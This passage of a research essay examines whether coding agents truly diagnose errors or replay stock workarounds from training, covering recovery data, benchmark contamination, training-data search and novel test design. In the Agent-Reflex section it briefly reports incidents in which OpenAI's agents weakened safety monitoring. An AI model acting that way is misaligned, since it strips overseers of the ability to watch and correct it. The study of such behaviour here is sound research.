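When an agent has a high success rate on unobstructed routes but fails on obstructed ones, experimenters can look for what it lacks by supplying it. If the agent succeeds once it receives its correct position, the problem was localization. If it succeeds when the destination is closer, the distance was too great, as it was for Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats in the larger maze. If neither helps, and removing a signal for the goal doesn't change where the agent goes, there is reason to doubt that it was pursuing the goal.

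## Coding agents and the workarounds in their training data

Coding agents are much harder to check than the taxi models, whose training files anyone can search for a wrong turn followed by a correction. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a computer. It is trained on several far larger sources, most of which are closed to outsiders and many of which are full of obstacles and workarounds.

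Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, but the command to install a required software package fails with an error. Programmers often run into this problem, and they usually install another version of the package, start again in a clean environment (a separate set of packages that old ones can't interfere with), or build the package from its source code instead of downloading a ready-made file. Each of these is a stock workaround, a standard response to a common failure that appears often in a coding agent's training data. An agent that installs another version and then runs the project's tests has passed a small blocked-path test. It may have worked out that this fix suits this error, or it may have repeated what usually follows such an error in its training data.

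### How a workaround gets into the model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A troubleshooting thread starts with an error message and continues with suggested fixes, so a model that predicts such threads well has to associate errors with fixes. Suppose that after a certain error line, 60% of threads first suggest installing another version, 25% a clean environment and 15% building from source. Training penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If the model had only the error line, its average penalty would be lowest with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. It would then favour installing another version whatever was wrong with the particular computer. Real threads also mention details such as version numbers, and a capable model uses them. A choice that depends more on such details is less like a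 memorized detour.

Public code leaves out many of the detours programmers took while writing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* that sources such as GitHub mostly hold final outputs or code changes, without the reasoning behind them. A project may specify version 1.4 of a package without recording the failed installation that led someone to choose it.

Developers can fill this gap by converting text into example agent trajectories. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects texts with multi-step procedures, such as tutorials, defines software tools for the steps, and rewrites each procedure as an interaction in which an agent uses those tools. An installation guide could become a trajectory this way. The pipeline also generates alternatives to the agent's actions and adds reasoning for choosing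 the best one. A model can learn the format of these comparisons too, so an agent that compares three fixes in writing may not have worked out which will succeed.

Fine-tuning on recorded trajectories changes how common each workaround is, because developers often keep only successful runs. Wang and colleagues, for example, had the model Kimi-K2 attempt real coding tasks and then trained two other models on its successes. In the earlier example, suppose that installing another version solves the problem in 50% of cases, a clean environment in 20% and building from source in 60%. Of 100 runs that use the three fixes in the proportions above, 30, 5 and 9 succeed and are kept, so the shares become 68%, 11% and 20%. Building from source is now more common than a clean environment, although it was less common in the threads.

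The recordings also carry over the habits of the model that made them. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to design training data for another model, and Claude Opus 4.8 generated example runs. A workaround in such data may come from runs that the newly trained model never carried out itself.

Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever leads to passing tests. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, built on a common method called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the results:

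A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

R is the reward for one attempt, and a positive A makes the actions in that attempt more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Every command in an attempt gets the same A. If the four passing attempts all installed another version of the package, training makes that step more likely, whether or not it helped solve the problem. Once all 16 attempts pass, A is zero for each and the task no longer changes the agent.

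### Recovery as training material

Developers now also produce recoveries on purpose. *TermiGen* (2026) adds hand-crafted errors to the trajectories of agents that type commands in a terminal, and uses the results to teach recovery. Xie and colleagues objected that such errors may differ from those agents make on their own. They therefore let a 9-billion-parameter model attempt terminal tasks and saved the computer's state whenever the model failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took over from the saved state. It could read the history of the attempt but received no details of the failed tests.

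The researchers kept a recovery only if it passed the tests, obeyed the task's rules and did not keep repeating the same failing commands. About 10,000 recoveries remained. They then used reinforcement learning, in which they also restarted the agent from its own failed states, made 16 attempts from each, and rewarded those that completed the task. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. If one of the failed attempts left a half-installed package, the training data may well show how to find and repair it.

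*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own training set with seven others for agents that operate computers and phones. Four of the seven contain only flawless runs. AgentNet includes slips by human demonstrators, and ProCUA-SFT includes failed runs but does not mark where they went wrong. Of the seven, only GUI-Reflection contains explicit corrections. Its developers inserted errors from templates into successful phone runs and followed each error immediately with a reflection and a fix. These runs average 3.8 steps. Runs in the *CUA-Recovery* paper's own set average 60 steps and start from agents' real failures, with up to 25 further steps between the mistake and the start of the recovery.

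An agent can learn different things from the two designs. A template that always pairs one kind of error with one kind of fix is close to a written list of memorized detours. A failure that has spread through several files and applications is harder to match with a single stored response, but an agent can still learn a routine for it, such as checking earlier work before continuing.

Other training programs interfere with the agent's tools. Meituan reports that it analysed the imperfections of real environments and added them to its reinforcement learning in stages of increasing complexity. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes three kinds of tool interference: request errors, truncated outputs and misleading responses. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates errors during training so that they match the mistakes the agent is making at that stage. An experimenter who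 disables a tool to see how such an agent copes may be recreating a situation from its training.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools randomly return a message that they were unavailable during training. A model with 3 billion parameters performed about as well with these failures in up to 5% of tool uses as it did without them. But the final test had no tool failures, so the result shows that the model could learn despite the interruptions, but not whether it learned to get around them.

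For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks, logged what the tools returned, and randomly injected the failures they found into training tasks. They kept a disrupted task only if recovery was possible. This makes sense for training, since an agent learns little from a hopeless task, but it also means that the agent rarely encounters an obstacle that should make it stop. It might learn to persist out of habit, though this is conjecture. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened safety monitoring in two incidents, which the company thought might be "benign" over-persistence but could not satisfactorily explain.

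### How far taught recoveries carry over

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models trained to correct inserted errors can still miss most of the errors that models make on their own. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by a fixed sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. In Sudoku, one model recognized 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the same model trained without inserted errors. Another model's rates in multiplication were 83% and 20%.

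The inserted errors could match real ones exactly. When the researchers sampled 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 real multiplication errors, the samples included the real error in at least 95% of cases for every model. Covering the right errors was therefore not enough. The models had apparently learned to react to errors that looked inserted, much as an agent might learn to react to a templated installation failure and miss a real one. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on toy problems, so the result may not hold for current coding agents.

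Training on recoveries from real failures seems to transfer better. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their recovery runs, then had it continue its predecessor's failed attempts at other tasks without telling it that anything was wrong. It detected the earlier error in 35.2% of cases, compared with 19.9% before training. A control model trained on the same amount of successful work reached only 23.6%, so extra practice in the same environment explains little of the gain. The trained model also completed more tasks on websites outside its training environment, 34.9% compared with 24.1%, counting the best of three attempts.

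Full recoveries remained rare even though the test had mostly instance novelty, since the researchers had built its tasks from the same pool of shorter tasks as the training tasks. No agent in the study, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fully recovered from more than 25.5% of its own failures in three attempts. Runs in which an agent noticed an error succeeded only slightly more often than the others, at an average of 15.6% compared with 12.2%.

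### What recovery statistics count

Coding agents often recover from errors in runs that succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) analyzed 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The runs came from seven models of the 2025 generation, each used with three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and people checked and finalized them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Signs of an error, such as an error message, were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

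These figures describe what agents did after an error but don't show where the response came from. Suppose an agent works through the same list of fixes after every failed installation. It tries another version, which doesn't help, and then a clean environment, which does, and the tests pass. An annotator would record an error, a response and a recovery, and would record the same things if the agent had chosen a clean environment because it had read that an old library was interfering. To tell the two cases apart, the annotators would have needed to know what each agent's training contained, or to change the error and run the agent again.

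The gap between 92% and 37% is also hard to interpret as a difference in ability. Zhao and colleagues counted responses only up to the point after which a run never recovered. Half of the failed runs had passed this point by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure typically appeared around step 16. Some agents may therefore have failed to respond in time because the first sign appeared after the cutoff.

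An older study, *Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025), examined 3,977 runs by eight coding agents. Among the most frequent errors was ModuleNotFoundError, Python's message that it cannot find a package, which is close to the installation example. Agents solved 54.6% of tasks in which they ran into errors and 54.4% of those in which they did not, but only 22.6% of those with more than 20 errors. Agents could evidently handle a few errors, either because they had good stock workarounds or because they diagnosed each problem afresh.

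### Benchmark solutions in the training data

Chen and colleagues took their runs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the code so that certain tests pass. The projects' developers fixed these bugs long ago, and their fixes are public.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had been trained on some of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, includes this finding in its September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Passing such a test is more suspicious, because the agent may have learned in training which of several correct solutions the test accepts.

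*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) had already tried to measure this exposure. In one experiment, models saw only the text of a bug report and had to name the file that contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. The models may simply have known the SWE-bench projects better, since those projects are very popular. That familiarity is harder to use as an explanation for a second experiment, in which models had to write the repaired function. Up to 35% of the function's five-token sequences matched the real fix, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

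An agent may fail to recall a fix even if its training data included it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 problems. Every agent failed on 12 problems whose public fixes each changed at most ten lines in a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but fixed none of the bugs. The evidence is therefore a reason to be suspicious of successes on this benchmark in general, but it is not enough to tell which of them were recalled.

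The danger for blocked-path tests is that an agent tries one repair, fails a test, and then writes the published solution from memory, which would look like learning from the failure. Memorized bug fixes are less likely to explain a detour around the failed installation, because a published fix rarely describes how to install the project. Recorded agent runs are a more likely source of such detours. More than 70% of the runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed were already public, so later models may have trained on them, including the recoveries.

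### Signs of a stock workaround

The order in which an agent tries fixes may show whether it is following habit. If it is, it should start with the fix that most often followed this kind of error in training, then try the others in order of frequency. No published study appears to have tested this prediction. A test would require counting the fixes in the training data, including those in fine-tuning runs, since these can reverse the order found in public threads.

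Even a confirmed prediction would be weak evidence, because common fixes are often common for good reasons. If each fix succeeds or fails independently of the others, the fastest approach on average is to try them in descending order of success probability divided by time. Suppose another version works with probability 0.5 and takes one minute, a clean environment works with probability 0.2 and takes two minutes, and building from source works with probability 0.6 and takes 20 minutes. The ratios are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03. An agent that calculated the fastest order would try the fixes in the same order as one that copied the troubleshooting threads.

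The two should differ when the error message rules out the usual fix. The table gives some examples.

| What the message reports | What it rules out | What could work |
|---|---|---|
| The installer tried to build the package but found no compiler | Building from source as things stand | A version that comes ready-made, or installing a compiler |
| The package needs an older library than the one another package requires | Building the same version from source | A clean environment |
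| The disk is full | A clean environment, which needs more space | Deleting files |
| The computer has no network connection | All three, unless the files are already there | Finding a local copy |

Agents sometimes persist with a fix after an error message has ruled it out. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared directory and some user accounts. Its first command used `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and failed because `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and used `sudo` in its next three commands, even though it had said before the last one that it would work without it. Many tutorials put `sudo` in front of such commands, so habit is a plausible explanation, but nobody traced this behavior to the agent's training.

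*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) suggests how common such behaviour is among failed runs. In 7.0% of them, the agent kept calling modules or options that did not exist, despite at least three errors. In another 5.1%, it repeated one command at least ten times with minor edits. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a broader rigidity, in that how much an agent read before editing and tested afterwards depended more on the agent than on the task. A fixed routine can still be a good one, since agents that read and tested more also succeeded more often.

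An agent may try a fix that cannot work for reasons other than habit. It may have misread the message, which Zhao and colleagues identified as the decisive error in 4.4% of failed runs, or it may not know what the message implies. If a message rules out two fixes, one common in training and one rare, an agent acting from habit should still try the common one more often. An agent that misunderstood the message would have less reason to prefer it.

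An experimenter could also keep the first line of the error and change only the detail that decides which fix will work, for instance from a missing compiler to a conflict between libraries. An agent that diagnoses the problem should switch from installing a ready-made version to creating a clean environment, while one that responds to the familiar first line should do the same thing both times. No published study appears to have tested either prediction. Both tests still use familiar fixes, so an agent could pass them by having memorized a response for each detail. Ruling that out would require something like an installer with new rules, for which no stock workaround exists.

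## Finding out what training contained

Whether a coding agent's fix was a stock workaround depends on what the agent's training contained, and the available evidence about that varies widely. Developers who log their own reinforcement learning runs can look up what an agent did during training. Outsiders can search a language model's training text if the developer has released it. For a closed model, outsiders have only dates, the developer's statements and indirect tests.

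### Searching reinforcement-learning logs

Suppose the maze agent gets round the closed door, and its developer has kept a log of every training episode, with its layout, observations, actions and rewards. The developer can count the episodes in which the agent met a closed door on its usual route, and how many of those ended with it taking another corridor to the goal. These counts leave out levels in which the agent never reached the door, whereas the generator's code gives only the probability that a level has a closed door on that route.

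If no episode fits, the nearest ones are worth replaying. It makes more sense to judge nearness by what blocked the agent and what it did next than by the number of squares that differ. By the number of squares, the nearest episode is probably the same maze with the door open, which contains no detour. As an example of the better comparison, even if no episode has a ball blocking a corridor, there may be hundreds in which the agent picked up a ball and then walked across the square where it had been. The ball in the corridor would then be less structurally novel than it seemed.

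Logs are often less complete than this. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, but the logs stored only hashes, short codes computed from each response. Hashes can confirm that two texts are identical, but they can't be used to recover a text or find similar ones, so Nautiyal had to generate new responses from a saved version of the model. Similarly, saved seeds would let researchers recreate the levels of a maze but not the agent's moves.

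Even a perfect match shows only that the alternative was available to the agent. To find out whether those episodes caused the behaviour, the developer has to remove them and train again. Nautiyal reports such a test for a planted habit, where the model earned a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Removing the rewarded responses reduced the share of test prompts showing the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs. Removing the same number of random responses made no difference.

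Removing a single episode from the training data would rarely change an agent's behaviour, because many other episodes may teach the same detour. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) examines a method that groups similar trajectories into clusters and attributes decisions to whole clusters. The study covers a grid world and four other environments. *TREX* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains smaller policies without particular trajectories and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones.

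### Exact search in an open corpus

A few developers release the text their language models were trained on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Smith and Hajishirzi, 2025) describes a family of models whose training stages and data points are all public, including a corpus that InfoQ (2025) puts at 9.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The datasets for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) are all open for download. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest of the recent releases, with models of up to 375 billion parameters and 21.6 terabytes of training data.

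K2-Horizon was trained on example runs by agents, the data most likely to contain recoveries, only after the main pretraining stage. For the later stages, the team offers the programs that generate the data. Regenerated runs may differ from those used in training, so searching them would show what kinds of recovery the programs produce, but not necessarily the exact recoveries in the training data.

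Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with a suffix array, which is a sorted list of starting points. Take the text "clean install failed clean install worked". Reading from each word to the end gives six strings, which in alphabetical order are:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
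| 1 | clean install failed clean install worked |
| 4 | clean install worked |
| 3 | failed clean install worked |
| 2 | install failed clean install worked |
| 5 | install worked |
| 6 | worked |

The suffix array is the left-hand column. Every phrase in the text begins at least one row, and sorting puts all the rows that begin with it next to each other. The program finds the first and last of these rows by repeatedly halving the list. The number of rows in that range is the number of times the phrase occurs, which is two for "clean install". Narrowing a list of five trillion entries to one takes about 43 halvings.

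The index takes 7 bytes per token, and on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens it counts the occurrences of a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It also returns their positions and the documents that contain them. It can find documents that contain several phrases, such as a line from an error message and a command that works around the problem.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built on this index, starts from a model's answer instead of a chosen phrase. For each point in the answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones and keeps the least likely of the rest, judged by how common their words are, at about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their words match the question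 and answer. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

Its developers warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, and sometimes the documents are irrelevant. The programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 about himself and got false claims about his career, along with training documents that shared phrases with the answer but were not about him. An agent's commands are likely to have the same problem, because a common installation command must occur in a vast number of documents, most of them unrelated to the error the agent faced.

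### The same workaround in other words

An exact search can also miss a workaround that was in the training data. An agent can install version 1.4 of a package with `pip`, with `conda`, or by editing the project's list of requirements and rerunning the setup script, and these three methods may have no lines in common.

Much smaller differences can make an exact search miss the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of known code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and tested how well different methods found the source among 100,000 candidates. Each method's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the true source, so 100% means that the source always came first. With fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace's method scored 44.3%, while a search that compared embeddings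 and then short fingerprints of the code scored 89.6%. OLMoTrace's method did better only with fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed word.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to search Olmo 3's training data for test problems in a different form. They computed embeddings for all of the later training data and 1% of the pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters, most of which look for shared strings, would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

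Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on data that included reworded versions of some problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at the rate they estimated for real training data. The models improved by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR problems that had no reworded version in the data. In related experiments, scores on other benchmarks mostly stayed the same. Since practice on a pattern can help with new instances of it, there is good reason to search training data for the pattern of an obstacle and its solution as well as for the exact case.

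### What an empty sample can rule out

Suppose someone reads 3,000 documents picked at random from a corpus and finds no example of the workaround. As with the generated levels, the probability of missing something that a share p of documents contain is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The reader can therefore be 95% confident that the workaround occurs in no more than about 0.1% of documents. A corpus of 100 million documents could still contain 100,000 cases, ten times the number of recoveries that Xie and colleagues used to train their terminal agent. To lower the limit to 1,000 cases, someone would have to read about 300,000 documents without finding the workaround.

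The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes every case. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge missed 30% of the matches in which the training text covered only part of a CodeForces problem. With that miss rate, the limit rises to about 143,000 cases. Spiesberger and colleagues also estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items restate a test problem in different words. A workaround that common would be absent from 30% of random samples of 3,000 documents.

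### Tracing behaviour with influence functions

Finding a workaround in the corpus leaves open whether the model learned its response from it. In principle, researchers could delete one document, train the model again and compare, but they cannot do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

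I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the output to be explained, such as the command an agent gave after an error. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so the product is a single number. In a training set of n documents, removing z should raise the loss on z′ by about I/n.

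If a model had one weight, with gradients of 3 and 2 and a curvature of 4, the influence I would be 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training documents, removing document z would make the output slightly less likely, raising its loss by 0.0015. If the two gradients had opposite signs, removing z would make the output more likely.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used it to compare how two models answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55%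 of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but for almost none of the mathematical questions. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated a solution method, and a document that influenced the answer to one question usually influenced answers to others of the same type.

If a few threads in the training data about the same error had most of the influence on a coding agent's detour, the agent would probably be repeating a stock workaround. Influence spread over many documents about diagnosing faults would suggest a more general procedure, though the agent might still apply it out of habit.

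The estimates are not reliable enough to settle this for a single detour. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. It also estimates the effect of one document at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of thousands of documents that share a workaround. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training data or changed its weight.

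Sindlinger and colleagues checked the method on small models by training one version with sentences of a certain kind and another without them. They then looked at the ten training sentences that the method ranked highest for outputs that depended on this difference. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences were of that kind. For another, at most 30% were, although a simple word-matching search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% were. Many of the other sentences were still related to the output, for example by mentioning one of the two names in a fact.

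Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. In Nautiyal's experiment, much of the apparent success of such methods came from the size of the gradients. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone matched or beat the best method that targeted the planted habit in two of three runs. When Nautiyal had the same model generate new responses, one seemingly clear result disappeared. Retraining gives firmer evidence but takes a lot of computation even for small studies. Retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU hours.

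### Closed models

An experimenter who can't inspect the training data can start by comparing dates. A model whose training ended in March cannot have read about a package released in May. But the package's installation errors probably resemble older ones, so the date guarantees only that the instance is new, unless the experimenter has also given the obstacle new rules. Developers may also add newer material in later training stages.

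Developers' statements can be useful when they disclose an overlap between training and test data, as OpenAI's did for SWE-bench Verified, but few are detailed enough to rule one out. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 points about pretraining. Releases with public weights but little public data averaged 5.2, and those with public data and code averaged 16.1. None of the 41 fully met the requirement on overlap. Documentation does not steadily improve either, since scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six.

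Membership inference is an indirect test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data, based on the model's outputs. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on, but also to texts that are easy to predict. Many earlier evaluations compared old texts with newer ones, so a method could succeed by detecting differences in topic or style.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by rerunning a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They made 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They could then compare their model with the released one, which had the same training apart from the replaced passages.

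When documents new to the model were added once to its training, methods that used only the model were close to chance at detecting them. The best ranked a trained document above an untrained one 56.6% of the time. Comparing with the released model raised this to 76.7%, but no outsider could make that comparison for a closed model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of untrained documents, the basic method caught only 3.8% of the trained ones. If one in 500 candidates had been in training, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

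Some texts are easier to detect. With the same ideal comparison and a separate threshold for each source, the method detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many programmers discuss errors. Repetition also helps, and the method detected 79% of scientific papers that had appeared in training eight times. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training in 80% of trials. A stock workaround may well be spread over many repeated, formulaic posts, so testing a collection suits it better than testing a single post.

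A collection test also needs comparison texts that resemble the training data as closely as the tested texts do but are known to be absent from it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers that neither model was trained on still became more predictable, because the added documents included many other papers. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with StackExchange posts that were also absent from training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Similarly, a model trained on many troubleshooting threads could appear to have been trained on a particular set of threads that it never saw.

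## Building a perturbation that training did not contain

Experimenters who can't inspect an agent's training data can still build an obstacle that is unlikely to be in it. Some methods achieve only instance novelty. Others aim for structural novelty, but they depend on the experimenter's judgement of which obstacles count as the same pattern.

### Keeping a class of detours out of training

Experimenters have the most control if they train the agent themselves. They define a class of detours by what blocks the way and what clears it, for example "a ball lies on the only route and the agent picks it up". Then they write a program that detects this pattern, discard every level in which it could occur, and train the agent on the rest. They should also run the detector over the logged trajectories, because an agent can create the pattern itself. An agent that can put balls down anywhere will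 sometimes drop one in a corridor and have to pick it up again.

This guarantees structural novelty only if the detector works. If 2% of a million levels contain the pattern and the detector misses 1% of those, 200 remain, and the agent may play each one hundreds of times. The definition of the pattern can also be too narrow. Deng and colleagues' robot hand practised with nearly locked joints under another name, and a maze might contain crates that the agent removes the same way it would remove a ball. Or the filter may remove too much. An agent that has never seen a ball in a corridor may fail because it doesn't recognize one there.

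For a large language model, the developer would have to filter both text and recorded runs by meaning, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters that look for shared strings miss most reworded material. The developer would then have to train the model from scratch. The method is therefore practical mainly for small agents.

### Drawing the change after training

An experimenter who has no access to the training data can freeze the agent's weights and only then choose the change at random. Suppose an agent controls a game with 20 commands, and the experimenter shuffles which command has which effect. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible assignments. Even if the agent trained for 10¹² episodes, each with a different assignment, the probability that one of them was the assignment drawn is at most

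10¹² / 20! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷

The bound holds for any choice of training episodes, even if the developer expected this kind of test, because the draw does not depend on those episodes. But the experimenter must use the first draw, because picking a favourite out of 100 raises the bound a hundredfold, to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

The bound covers the whole assignment, but a detour may need only part of it. If getting around an obstacle takes six of the 20 commands, there are only 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 27,907,200 ways to assign those six. If the 10¹² training assignments were also random, about 36,000 of them would match the test on all six. An experimenter should therefore count only the possibilities that would change the solution.

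Even when this number is large enough, the draw provides only instance novelty, meaning that the particular assignment is new but the kind of problem is not. An agent trained on shuffled commands may have learned to try each command once, note its effect and continue, as OpenAI's robot hand learned to adjust to an unfamiliar cube. This routine works on any assignment, so the agent would be applying a solution it had already learned.

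### New combinations of familiar parts

Another approach is to train the agent on every part of the test, but never on the parts combined as they are in the test. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how well a set of database questions meets this condition, calling the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

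Their measure compares the frequencies in training, p, with those in the test, q:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

D_A = 1 − C₀.₅ for atoms, and D_C = 1 − C₀.₁ for compounds

Both divergences range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. A good test has a low atom divergence D_A, so that every part is familiar, and a high compound divergence D_C. Keysers and colleagues allow a D_A of at most 0.02. For compounds they use the small exponent 0.1 because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

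For example, a maze game might have two obstacles, a gate and a pit, and two devices that can clear them, a lever and a floor plate. In half of the training levels a lever opens a gate, and in the other half a plate covers a pit. The test levels swap the devices. Each of the four parts makes up a quarter of all parts in both sets, so C₀.₅ = 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 1 and D_A = 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so every term of C₀.₁ is zero and D_C = 1.

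Suppose 1% of the training levels contain a swapped pair by mistake, split evenly between the two pairs. Then C₀.₁ = 2 × 0.005^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.63, and D_C falls to 0.37. The table shows how quickly D_C falls as more swapped pairs enter training, while D_A remains 0.

| Training levels with a swapped pair | Compound divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.21 |
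| 50% | 0.07 |

The full method also gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside larger ones, to avoid counting them twice. Keysers and colleagues reached compound divergences of about 0.7 on their database questions, compared with 0 for a random split. The three kinds of network they trained did worse as the divergence rose.

To construct such a split, *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) first makes sure that every atom occurs at least once in training. It then swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as a swap raises the compound divergence without removing an atom from training. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies compound divergence to recorded actions, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as atoms. An agent's commands can often be divided into verbs and nouns too, such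 as "pick up" and "ball".

A high divergence does not guarantee that the agent needs a new solution. In the maze game, an agent could clear all four combinations by simply going to the nearest device whenever its way is blocked. Experimenters can write simple habits like this as short programs, run them on the held-out levels and discard every level that any of the programs solves.

### New effects for old actions

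Changing the rules of the environment can make a detour structurally new even though every object in it is familiar. The experimenter lists what each action did in training, gives one action an effect it never had, and lets the agent discover the change. If the effect is new, the agent cannot have learned a response specific to it during training.

An agent can handle many rule changes that seem new by using habits it learned in training. In Balloch and colleagues' NovGrid, a different key opens the door after training, but an agent that habitually tries every key would still get through. An invented programming interface has the same weakness if only its names are new. A coding agent can work out that a made-up command installs packages and then try its usual fixes, so the experimenter has to change how the command behaves.

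*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) describes an environment that changes a rule mid-episode. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. If it stays still for more than a set number of steps, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears that unlocks the door when the agent steps on it. If it stays still even longer, the grid grows, for example from 4 by 4 squares to 6 by 6, and the agent has to start again from its original position.

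Because inactivity triggers the change, an agent that walks straight to the key and the door never encounters it. Disabling the key when the agent picks it up would be a better test of a competent agent. The larger grid is also a problem for a blocked-path test, because it makes the maze harder at the same time as the rule changes. Finally, the environment's state includes a flag that shows whether the change is active. An agent that receives this flag during training could learn to use the key when the flag is off and the tile when the flag is on.

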